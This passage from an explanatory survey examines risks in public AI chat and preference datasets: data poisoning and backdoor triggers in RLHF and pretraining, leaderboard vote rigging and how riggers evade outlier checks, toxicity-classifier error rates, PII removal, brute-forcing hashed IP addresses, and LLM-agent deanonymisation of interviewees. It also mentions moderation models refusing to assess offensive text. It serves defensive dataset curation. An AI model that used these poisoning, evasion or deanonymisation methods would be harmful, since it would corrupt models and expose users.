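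The finished assistant was harder to corrupt. An attacker had to manipulate about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, for the effect to survive reinforcement learning, when the attacker can no longer choose or label the replies. Smaller amounts were enough when the attack covered a single topic or training ran for longer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of bad examples matters much more than their share of the dataset, so a large dataset is not necessarily safer than a small one. During pretraining, when a model first learns from general text, 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a secret phrase, but 100 were not. The 250 documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times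 as much clean text as the smallest. In supervised fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the attack.

A million-conversation dataset therefore gets little protection from its size. But Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and didn't check whether the effects of poisoned pretraining survive realistic safety training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly wore the effect away.

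An ordinary user has less power than these attackers, because the user can't edit the dataset or write the model's replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what such a user could do with only prompts and votes. Their simulated attacker prompted a model so that it sometimes stated a falsehood, then voted for the falsehood. In a multiple-choice test about invented financial news, the model picked the false answer 34% of the time at first, and 73% of the time after training on 100 planted examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones.

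The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 planted examples, the model generally went back to its old answers about the news and an imaginary animal. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, only 16% of answers contained false content. Insecure code was a worrying exception, as 200 planted examples out of 2,000 put a known security flaw into 60% of the model's solutions. Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing bad tendencies than to replace its knowledge.

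*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a great many. Reversing labels already in the dataset may require fewer changes, but the attacker would need access to the files, which a labelling vendor or someone who reposts a copy would have.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the HH preference pairs favoured replies with a negative stance towards AI. After training, two models preferred the planted reply in about 99% of those pairs. They still improved on the standard HH test, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the training had succeeded. The stance carried over to new prompts only to a limited extent.

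### Defences and how attackers get round them

Limits on each account or IP address are the simplest defence, and Chatbot Arena's designers included daily voting limits. These work well against a fraud that needs 10,000 votes from one person, but less well when a few hundred votes are enough or the rigger has many accounts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that sites may need to make voters log in and verify themselves, and should stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting. Verification would make fake accounts harder to create, but it would also put off honest visitors and require the site to hold more personal information. OpenAssistant's published settings limit how many unfinished tasks a volunteer can hold at once, but not how many they can complete.

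Agreement among independent annotators is a stronger safeguard, at least for clear cases. OpenAssistant merged its three rankings with a method called ranked pairs, which counts how many people preferred each reply in every pair. It then accepts the results one by one, starting with the largest majority and skipping any that would create a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If two honest people rank three replies A, B, C and a saboteur ranks them C, B, A, the honest order wins every pair by two to one.

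When two honest annotators disagree, an attacker who is the third annotator casts the deciding vote. Suppose an attacker runs 5% of the accounts, all accounts are equally active, and the site assigns three at random to each comparison. Suppose also that two honest annotators agree 63% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its workers. The attacker then holds a majority in 0.7% of comparisons and the deciding vote in another 5%. With a single annotator per comparison, the attacker would decide 5%, so tripling the cost of labelling adds almost no protection on close calls. The extra annotators help much more when one reply is openly harmful, because honest people then nearly always agree and the attacker decides little more than the 0.7%.

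Rando and Tramèr suggest the cheaper precaution of having one person write the prompt and another rank the replies. In HH the same worker did both, and the paper's simulated attacker exploited this. OpenAssistant separates the tasks, but Chatbot Arena can't easily do so because its visitors come to ask their own questions.

Outlier checks look for accounts or votes that don't fit the usual pattern. Min and colleagues tested three:

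- Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the crudest fraud, even when the limit was 100 votes. A rigger can avoid this by varying the votes.
- A statistical test for unusual voters worked until the rigger made about 20% of the votes look normal. Detection then fell to 20%, while the rigger lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.
- Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results still left the better attacks with a gain of at least six places. This filter also throws out honest votes for a weak model that happened to give the better answer.

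None of these checks can catch someone who votes honestly on skewed prompts. To address this, Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. A publisher can do the same before release, or at least report how many prompts each account contributed in each language and topic.

Developers can also make training less sensitive to manipulated feedback. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the preference pairs that most influence the model, or giving them less weight. This limits the harm a given number of reversed labels can do, but the developer has to guess that number. It also distorts the results a little, because some of the most influential pairs will be honest. When a program can check the answers to a task, developers can train without preference labels, so there are none to poison,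 as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. That may suit mathematics, but a program cannot check qualities such as tact in a letter.

For each message and label, the project should record which account produced it and when, which model wrote the reply, and which version of the site and guidelines was in use. If an account turns out to be malicious, moderators can use these provenance records to remove everything it contributed, including its votes on other people's messages. A checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, lets users confirm that they have the original dataset. Neither measure shows that a contributor was honest. The project should normally keep the account records private, because publishing them would make it easier to link one person's conversations.

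A project can use these records to test whether suspect accounts affected the model, by training one model on all the data and another without the suspects' contributions. Because any change in the data alters a model a little, the project also needs several control models, each trained without an equal number of randomly chosen contributions. Fleisig and colleagues used this kind of control when they removed models from the LMArena rankings, and found that random removals explained some but not all of the change in rankings.

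Reward models are a good place to start because they take less compute to train than finished assistants, and in Rando and Tramèr's experiment a tenth as much poisoned data was enough to affect them. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret word will look the same as the controls on every ordinary test, so someone first has to read the suspected contributors' messages and look for odd words, repeated claims or a favourite topic to test.

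## Finding harmful text with automatic classifiers

Moderators can read thousands of messages before release, but not a million conversations, so publishers of large logs rely on toxicity classifiers. Most published figures for how much harmful text a dataset contains are counts of what one classifier flagged.

### From text to score to flag

Suppose Marta tells the chatbot that her landlord is a greedy idiot. The classifier splits her message into tokens, and a neural network computes a number, z, for each category. The classifier then turns each z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which reward models also use for preferences.

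If z is 1.4 for "insult" and −4 for "threat", the scores are about 0.80 and 0.02. They don't have to add up to 1, because a message can belong to several categories or to none.

A classifier's scores depend on its training examples. Detoxify, which OpenAssistant used, was trained on online comments that people had labelled. Many newer moderation tools are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" is used as the score.

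Someone has to choose a threshold to turn scores into flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags Marta's message as an insult, but at 0.9 it does not. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful text that the classifier finds. It usually lowers precision, the share of flags that are correct.

A classifier's detection rate can depend heavily on whether borderline text counts as harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 moderation systems on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. One of them, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. It detected 94.9% of the harmful prompts when "controversial" counted as harmful, and 82.3% when it didn't.

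A score of 0.80 also doesn't mean that 80% of messages with that score are insults. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) used six open general-purpose language models as moderators and found that all of them were overconfident, in that they were right less often than their scores implied. A publisher can largely correct this overconfidence with a single adjustment fitted on some hand-labelled text. The adjustment makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't correct any misclassified messages.

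### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on how rare harmful text is. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, OpenAI's current moderation tool detected 74.1% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. Its precision was about 99% because most of the prompts in that test were harmful.

Now suppose a publisher runs the same tool on 100,000 chat messages, of which 1% are harmful:

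- Of the 1,000 harmful messages, the tool flags 741.
- Of the 99,000 harmless messages, it flags 2,277.
- Precision is 741 / (741 + 2,277), or about 25%.

Three in four flags are wrong, although the classifier is no worse than before. If 10% of the messages were harmful, about 78% of the flags would be correct.

Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but with so few prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, the example above would have 949 correct flags and 1,287 wrong ones. Both tools probably make more mistakes in practice, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, which is common in real chats.

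### Two tools on WildChat

Zhao and colleagues ran both Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool over WildChat. They flagged these shares of user turns (a user turn is one message from a user):

| Flagged by | Share of user turns |
|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% |
| OpenAI's tool | 6.05% |
| Either | 10.46% |
| Both | 3.73% |

Most of the flagged turns were flagged by only one of the two tools, perhaps partly because the threshold for Detoxify was just 0.1.

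The overlap can be used to estimate how many harmful turns both tools missed, but the estimate may be unreliable. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one batch, then catch another. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake must hold many more fish than they marked.

Here, Detoxify's flags are the marked fish. OpenAI's tool flagged 3.73 / 8.12, or 46%, of them. If Detoxify's flags were a fair sample of all harmful turns, OpenAI's tool would find 46% of harmful turns in general, and its 6.05% would be 46% of the total:

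8.12 × 6.05 / 3.73 ≈ 13.2%

That would leave about 2.7% of user turns harmful but unflagged. But the method assumes that every flag is correct and that the tools make their mistakes independently, and neither is true.

False alarms usually push the estimate up. If every turn that both tools flagged is harmful, but half of the turns that only one tool flagged are harmless, the same formula gives 7.8%.

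When both tools tend to miss the same harmful text, the estimate is biased downward. If another 10% of user turns were polite requests for help with fraud and neither tool flagged them, the four figures in the table and the 13.2% estimate would stay the same, although the true share would be far higher. This is a realistic worry because both tools react strongly to explicit wording.

The capture-recapture estimate also fails when the tools are designed to detect different things. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) studied 1.5 million English user turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It compared a list of text patterns for insults, threats and pressure aimed at the assistant with the harassment and hate labels from OpenAI's tool. The patterns flagged 31,755 turns and OpenAI's tool flagged 16,484, but both flagged only 3,240 of the same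 turns. Capture-recapture would imply from these counts that users mistreated the assistant in 10.8% of turns.

But most of the flags were wrong for this purpose. Zeng and colleagues had a language model check samples of them, and it confirmed about 40% of the flags from the patterns alone, 35% of those from both tools and 8% of those from OpenAI's tool alone. Applying the formula only to the flags that such a check would confirm lowers the estimate from 10.8% to 1.6%. WildChat's 13.2% could be too high or too low by a similar factor, and finding out would require reading some of the turns.

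### Comparing datasets

Flag rates are comparable only if they come from the same tool and count the same unit. These are the shares of user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged:

| Dataset | Flagged user turns | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.53% | Zhao and colleagues |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | Yan and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, sample of 1,000 | 3.08% | Zhao and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, all English turns | 3.65% | Zeng and colleagues |
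| WildChat | 6.05% | Zhao and colleagues |

For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected chats that users of five commercial services had shared through public links. They also ran Detoxify with WildChat's threshold, and it flagged 4.1% of user turns, about half WildChat's rate. The lower rate makes sense, because few people publicly share their most embarrassing chats. Even this comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI has replaced its tool several times and the rates come from different years.

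OpenAssistant's rate of flagged text is low partly because of its rules against illegal requests and the work of its moderators. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are closer to what people typed. Workers on the red-team half of HH were asked to provoke harmful responses, so a high rate there would show only that they did so.

LMSYS-Chat-1M also has a much-quoted figure of 54,427 flagged conversations in a million, or 5.4%. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation if OpenAI's tool flagged any message in it, including the assistant's. A long conversation has more chances to contain a flagged message, so this figure will normally be higher than the rate for single turns. WildChat's rate on user turns is nearly twice that of LMSYS-Chat-1M, but comparing the 5.4% figure with WildChat's 6.05% would make the two datasets look almost equally toxic.

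The public version of the larger WildChat-4.8M has 3.20 million conversations, after the publishers removed 1.54 million toxic ones, about a third of the total, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). This share calls for the same care because it also counts whole conversations.

Repeated text can inflate any of these rates. In the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, 37% of the turns flagged by Zeng and colleagues' two methods were exact copies of earlier flagged turns. One jailbreak template accounted for 191 of them. Publishers should report the rate before and after removing duplicates.

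A site's flag rate also depends on which users its models attract. Zeng and colleagues found harassment flags in 0.54% of conversations with one model and 7.21% of those with another. Most of this difference appeared in users' first messages, before the models had replied. A publisher who adds conversations with an "uncensored" model should therefore expect the rate to rise, even if that model behaves well.

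### What the flags are about

Most flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were flagged for sexual content. Of the 54,427 flagged conversations, 33,968 had a flag for sexual content, 21,167 for harassment, 9,499 for violence, 3,591 for hate and 863 for self-harm. A conversation can have several flags. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in single turns, where OpenAI's tool flagged 3.65% of English user turns overall and 2.58% for sexual content.

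Much of the text that classifiers flag is erotic fiction and roleplay. Some of it is a serious problem, especially when it involves children or real people, but much of it describes fictional adults. A dataset with a high flag rate may therefore be less dangerous than one with a low flag rate that contains a few hundred working recipes for poison.

A classifier's categories also limit what it can find. The five categories in the LMSYS figures do not clearly cover fraud, stolen passwords or false medical claims. In Marta's preference pair, the reply she rejected threatened to tell the landlord's employer about his drinking. This is close to blackmail, but it contains no slurs, sex or violence, so a classifier with these categories could easily miss it.

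Checking for a different list of harms can give very different results. *sharetrawl*, a weekly collection of publicly shared chats, used two language models to look for a wider range of harms. In the September 2026 version, the models flagged 14,998 conversations, including 12,564 for misinformation and 1,921 for sexual content. Part of the difference comes from the chats themselves, since a third of them are with Grok, which has looser rules than most chatbots. But counting only sexual, hateful and violent messages would not have revealed the misinformation.

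### Comparing the tools with people

Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues compared Detoxify's scores on 115,153 OpenAssistant messages with volunteers' labels for hate speech, sexual content and "not appropriate" messages. Each label correlated with at least one of Detoxify's six categories, and each category with at least one label, so the scores and labels partly agree. These correlations don't measure the classifier's recall, because its scores could correlate well with the labels even if it missed half of the harmful messages.

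The comparison covered only English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, the OpenAssistant languages that Detoxify supports. These five make up over 83% of the messages. The comparison doesn't show whether Detoxify's scores are meaningful for the other 30 languages in which the project collected messages.

Zheng and colleagues tested several tools on a harder set of messages. After finding harmful messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M that OpenAI's tool had not flagged, they selected 110 messages and labelled them by hand. About 20 belonged to each of five categories, and 25 were harmless. They scored each tool by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), so a tool scores well only if both are high. They also gave some models one worked example before the test.

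| Tool | F1 with one example | F1 without an example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-moderator-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| OpenAI moderation, version 006 | not tested | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-moderator-7B, a small model, on flagged messages from their own dataset, with explanations written by GPT-4. It did almost as well as GPT-4, so publishers may be able to screen private chats without sending them to an outside company.

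However, the test was unfair to OpenAI's tool. Zheng and colleagues chose messages that version 005 had missed and then tested version 006, which probably misses many of the same kinds of message. The test left out the easy messages that version 005 had caught, so the score of 0.36 is a poor guide to how the tool performs on ordinary chats. With only 110 messages, small differences between the other models are not very informative either. The test does show that the tool misses harmful messages, and Zheng and colleagues reasonably suspect that more of the dataset is harmful than the 5% the tool flagged.

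The lowest scores were due to refusals. Llama-2-7B-chat refused nearly every task, apparently because the messages were offensive, and Claude 2 refused some. A publisher who uses a language model for screening should have a person check any message the model refuses to assess, because a script that records every refusal as "not flagged" would let some of the worst messages through.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023) is a set of real chats that four researchers labelled for toxicity, and developers often use it to test moderation tools. It covers only English and only the first exchange of each conversation. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined the labels and found many cases of erotica and harassment that were harmful under one written policy and acceptable under another. It also found chats with an offensive prompt and no reply, which count as toxic if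 the label applies to the user's words and as safe if it applies to the assistant's. A tool can score lower on such cases only because it follows a different rule from the one used for the labels.

### Where classifiers go wrong

Words for minorities often appear in abusive comments in a classifier's training data, so the classifier may treat the words themselves as evidence of abuse. Hu gives the example of a text that describes coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing, which two of the models in the study flagged. If a publisher deletes everything flagged, it will remove messages by gay people and other minorities more often than other messages, and the data left for training a model will contain fewer ordinary conversations about their lives.

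Classifiers can also miss harmful text, which is just as troubling. Another model passed a statement, free of slurs and swear words, that schools should exclude disabled children.

A word that is an insult in one community can be a greeting in another. If the people who labelled a classifier's training data didn't know a dialect, such as African American English, the classifier can learn to make the same mistakes they did. Hu doesn't break down the results by dialect, so they don't show how often this happens with newer models.

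Classifiers score the words in a message, but the same words can be a threat, a line in a crime novel or a comment that someone wants translated. When Zeng and colleagues checked their pattern list, they counted quotations, fiction, code and translation requests as false alarms. After this check, only 11.5% of the profanity flags and 1.3% of the hate flags remained. Their list is much cruder than a neural classifier, but OpenAI's tool had a related problem. Many of its harassment flags were on requests to write something offensive, such as racist jokes. Those requests may well deserve a flag, but they don't show that the user was abusing anyone.

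A classifier will score text in a language it wasn't trained on, but the score may be low simply because it can't recognise the words, so a harmful message can look clean. Yan and colleagues avoided these meaningless scores by running Detoxify only on languages it supports. Messages in other languages still need another check. Translating them into English first helps more with plain requests than with slang.

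Detoxify reads at most 512 tokens, while user messages in the latest public version of WildChat average almost 2,000, so it can miss a threat at the end of a pasted document. The sharetrawl project splits long conversations into overlapping or successive windows and keeps the highest score. This method is easy to copy, but it gives a long text more chances of a false alarm.

### How much better are the newer tools?

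Detoxify dates from 2020, but researchers still use it as a baseline. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) compared it with two newer models on about 28,000 social media posts. One newer model matched or beat Detoxify on F1, and the other generally did worse than the first. Detoxify still appears to have some use for finding rude posts, which is close to its original purpose, but detecting requests for help with a crime is a different task.

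On such requests, the best current tools do well. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, these were some of the results for user prompts:

| Tool | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% |
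| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The prompts covered 11 categories, including privacy, cyber attacks and weapons. This puts tools that check for fewer categories, such as ShieldGemma, at a disadvantage. It may also partly explain the poor result of OpenAI's free tool, which is still the usual choice for chat datasets. The general-purpose models, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Haiku 4.5, received a very short instruction. A longer instruction raised the accuracy of a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 74.5% to 84.5%, but lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2. A publisher should therefore test a general-purpose model with the exact instruction it will use.

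Cost is no longer much of a reason to use an old tool. Publishers can run Qwen3Guard on their own hardware, so they don't have to send private chats to an outside service. Waibl and colleagues' figures imply that processing a million short prompts in batches costs about $4. Real logs contain longer messages and would cost more, but probably still far less than a week of an annotator's time.

Classifiers did worse in Hu's test, partly because it included harder material, such as harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The test drew about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, and half of the items were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Models built for moderation flagged fewer harmless items on average than general models did, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2%.

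The best choice depends on how rare harm is and how much a miss matters. Hu adds up the two kinds of error in one formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of text that is harmful, and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. If 2% of messages are harmful and both errors matter equally, the expected loss is 0.11 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model in the study. OLMo's loss is lower because it rarely flags anything. If a miss is instead ten times as bad as a false alarm, both models have a loss of about 0.20. For a dataset that anyone can download and copy, λ should probably be higher than ten, which favours Qwen2.5-32B because it misses less harmful text.

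*FlexGuard* (2026) points out that these benchmarks fix in advance what counts as harmful, so they don't show how a tool performs under a stricter or looser policy. A publisher with its own policy has to test the tool on its own data.

### Estimating what the classifier missed

The only way to find out how much harmful text is left is to have people read some of the text that the classifier did not flag. A publisher could do it like this:

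1. Write down what counts as harmful, with examples of quotations, fiction and other borderline cases.
2. Choose one unit, such as the user turn, and remove exact duplicates.
3. Run the classifier, or preferably two different ones, and separate the flagged turns from the unflagged ones.
4. Draw a random sample from each group. Take extra samples from languages the classifier handles badly.
5. Mix the samples and give them to two readers who can see the surrounding conversation but not the flags. Let a third person settle disagreements.
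6. Multiply the share of harmful turns in each sample by the size of its group, and add up the results.

Suppose a dataset has a million user turns and the classifier flags 50,000 of them. Readers check 400 flagged turns and find 240 harmful, so precision is about 60% and about 30,000 of the flagged turns are harmful. They also check 1,000 unflagged turns and find five harmful, a rate of 0.5%, which suggests about 4,750 harmful turns among the 950,000 unflagged. The dataset therefore has roughly 34,750 harmful turns, of which the classifier found about 86%.

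This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five cases. The 95% confidence interval for the harmful share of unflagged turns runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so between 2,000 and 11,000 harmful turns could remain, and recall could be anywhere from 73% to 94%. The publisher should report this range with the estimate. Reviewers should read mostly unflagged turns, because a small error in the estimated share is multiplied by a very large number of turns.

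Readers can narrow the range by checking more of the turns that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be common, and then weighting each group by its true size. This works only if the classifier tends to make its mistakes on the cases it is unsure about. When Hu set aside the half of the items that Qwen2.5-32B was least confident about, its error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% on the rest. OLMo still got 24.7% wrong after the same step. The sample therefore also has to include some turns that the classifier scored as perfectly safe.

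Zeng and colleagues checked 29 turns that neither of their methods had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment. The confidence interval for the share of unflagged turns containing mistreatment runs from 5.5% to 30.6%, or about 78,000 to 436,000 turns. The check shows that their methods miss many cases, but the sample is much too small to estimate how many.

In sharetrawl, a stronger model rechecked 2,000 conversations that a cheap model had rejected as harmless, and flagged only one. This implies at most 429 missed conversations among the 151,783 rejected. The sample is large enough, but no person read it. The stronger model also decides what counts as harmful in the rest of the dataset, so both the flags and the check miss any harm it fails to recognise. People could fix this by reading a few hundred of the 2,000 conversations.

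Random samples are likely to miss very rare text, even when it is very harmful. If a million turns include 20 usable instructions for a weapon, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them. To find such text, a publisher needs targeted searches in several phrasings and languages, and someone with the expertise to judge the results. When a search finds a harmful message, the rest of the conversation is worth reading too, because on all five services in ShareChat, users whose messages were more toxic also tended to get more toxic replies.

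Sexual material involving children needs a separate process, because viewing it can harm reviewers and storing it may be illegal. The sharetrawl maintainers screen for it automatically before every update. If the screening model returns a refusal or the check fails to finish, they withhold the conversation.

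## Removing personal information and testing whether people can still be identified

Marta's letter to her landlord would pass a toxicity check, but it contains his name and street. Publishers look for such details with other tools, which are good at finding phone numbers and email addresses but often miss ordinary facts that together identify one person.

### The usual clean-up

The simplest tools are pattern rules. Email addresses all have the same format, so a short rule finds nearly all of them. A rule for credit card numbers can also check the last digit, which is calculated from the others. Names have no fixed format, so publishers find them with named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks words that seem to name people, places or organisations.

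The publisher then has to choose how to replace each detail. Blanks are simple, but a chat about three people becomes hard to follow if all three names are blank. Numbered labels such as PERSON_1 and PERSON_2 keep them apart. Invented names read most naturally, and they also hide any real names the tool missed, since a reader can't tell which are real. But they add false information to the data, and an invented name may belong to a real person. Some conversations, such as those with a pasted CV, contain so many personal details that it is safer to remove the whole conversation.

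Zhao and colleagues used Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio, a separate name recogniser and their own rules to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses from WildChat in ten languages, including the most common ones. WildChat contains 68 languages, and names in the other 58 probably got much less protection. The researchers also replaced each IP address with its country, state and hash (the scrambled form of the address).

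Suppose Marta also wrote that her landlord owns the flat above the only bakery in her village and has just retired as a head teacher. This clean-up would probably remove his name but keep the rest, so anyone from the village would still know who he is.

### Hashed addresses

A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, so every chat from Marta's home connection carries the same hash. If she asked about her deposit in March, a rash in May and a job application in June, anyone can sort the dataset by hash and read the three chats together. Browser details help distinguish her from others in her household.

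Researchers routinely link WildChat conversations this way. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) combines the hash with country and state to follow users over time, but treats the results with caution because logins and cookies identify users much more reliably.

Although a hash is meant to be impossible to reverse, an attacker can recover the input when there are few possibilities to try. IPv4, the older and still common type of IP address, has 32 bits, so there are only 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion addresses. A modern graphics card can compute billions of common hashes per second, so an attacker can hash every address in seconds and find the one that matches Marta's hash. Her internet provider, or a website that logged her visit, could then connect the address to her. WildChat's timestamps would help, since the same address can be assigned to different people at different times.

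The publisher can prevent this by mixing a long secret key into every hash, because an attacker can't build the lookup table without the key. The publisher should destroy the key after the last update. Zhao and colleagues don't mention a key when they describe this step, so readers can't tell how well the hashes protect the addresses.

Even with a keyed hash, anyone can link Marta's chats, because they all share the same hash. Changing the key every month would limit the links to chats from the same month. LMSYS-Chat-1M goes further and includes no user identifiers or timestamps. *RAW* (2026), which measures models' behaviour in both datasets, shows that without these fields researchers can't correct for changes over time or for a few users who wrote many of the chats, as they can in WildChat. Someone who only wants text for supervised fine-tuning needs neither field.

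Removing the hash makes it harder to link a user's chats, but some can still be linked through their text. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 172,509 recent WildChat conversations from 25,357 users. The researchers told users apart by hash and browser details, then hid these identifiers on the newest quarter of the chats and tried to match those chats to older ones by content and style. They correctly linked at least one chat for up to about 10% of the users who appeared in both parts, compared with at most 1% by guessing. Rewriting the text to disguise its style, or replacing names with labels, made little difference.

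False matches make these results less worrying. At the setting that correctly linked 10% of users with older chats, the method also wrongly linked 10% of users without any. If an attacker had older chats from 1,000 people in a release and none from the other 9,000, the method would produce about 100 correct links and 900 false ones. But it worked on short texts, with a median of 45 words per conversation, and an attacker could check the suggested links by other means. For programmers' chats with coding assistants, which are longer and more repetitive, it correctly linked 50–75% of users, although that test included only about 30 people.

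### What a second detector found

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, checked how much personal information remained in WildChat after the clean-up. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per hashed address, and ran a second, commercial detector from Microsoft on them. It detected personal information in over 70% of the users' queries. The rate was 48% even for translation requests, perhaps because people paste in letters and documents.

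The 70% figure overstates how many people the dataset exposes, for three reasons:

- **Fiction.** Names were one of the most common detections, and a large part of WildChat consists of stories. The detector can't tell an invented character from the user's ex-girlfriend.
- **Organisations.** These were also very common. By this count, a question about Toyota's share price contains personal information.
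- **Errors.** The detector labelled pieces of code as web addresses. None of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers was one.

Not all the errors were harmless. Most of the supposed bank account numbers were access tokens, which can let a stranger use someone's account with an online service. There were few detections of email and street addresses, but nearly all were correct, and many of the addresses belonged to real people. The researchers dropped the passport category because it was so unreliable, but one of the numbers in it was a real passport number.

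They also found that almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive topic outside the standard categories, such as sexual preferences or drug use. GPT-4 assigned these labels, and the researchers checked 20 conversations for each topic by hand. On average, 87% of the labels were correct. This check can't measure how many sensitive chats GPT-4 missed. The share could also be higher in the full dataset, because the sample included only one chat per address and some users repeatedly asked for erotic stories.

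The 15% figure matters more than the 70%. The harm comes from connecting a name to something the person wants to keep private, and rarely from the name alone, since many names are public. Removing names leaves the private information in the file, so a single missed name, or a later link to other data, can connect it to the person.

### What a good detector leaves behind

Suppose 5% of a million conversations contain one identifier each, and the detector finds 95% of them:

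- Conversations with an identifier: 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000
- Identifiers removed: 50,000 × 0.95 = 47,500
- Identifiers left: 2,500

If 50,000 conversations each contained one identifier, a publisher could truthfully report 95% recall and still leave identifiers in 2,500 of them. If each conversation contained three identifiers, and the detector missed each one independently, the chance of catching all three would be 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. About 7,100 conversations would then still contain at least one identifier.

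A second detector that also found 95% would leave only 125 of the 2,500 if its errors were independent of the first's. The actual number would probably be higher because detectors, like toxicity classifiers, tend to miss the same things, such as misspelt names or phone numbers written out in words. People therefore still have to read a random sample of the cleaned text. Because they would be counting names and numbers, they would probably overlook descriptions that could identify someone without either, such as "the retired head teacher who owns the flat above the bakery".

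### Finding people without their names

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI had conducted with professionals about how they use AI at work, after redacting some identifying details. The transcripts are a good comparison for chat logs because they are also conversations between a person and an AI that were redacted before public release.

Within weeks, Li had tried to identify the interviewees using AI agents, language models that can search the web and act over several steps (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and Li linked six of these to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identify the interviewee outright, while the others narrow the search to a few co-authors. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

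Other researchers then tried the same dataset:

| Study | Interviews | Matches | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | compared transcripts with publications by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | the scientist interviews | 6 | compared the clues with public evidence |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | judged each match by hand and rejected 2 more |
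| Wen and Li | all 1,250 | 43 | required the same name in at least three of four runs |

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, can't tell whether their six people are the same as Li's, because neither study names them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, concede that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of their results or Li's. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, have the same problem. Their agent was consistent across four runs, but it could have made the same mistake each time.

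The percentages also depend on the denominator. The six scientists Li identified are 25% of the interviews attempted but about 5% of all the scientists. The 43 people Wen and Li identified are 3.4% of all participants, with a higher rate among scientists, whose published papers make them easier to trace. The average participant is therefore fairly safe from these attacks for now, but some kinds of participant are not.

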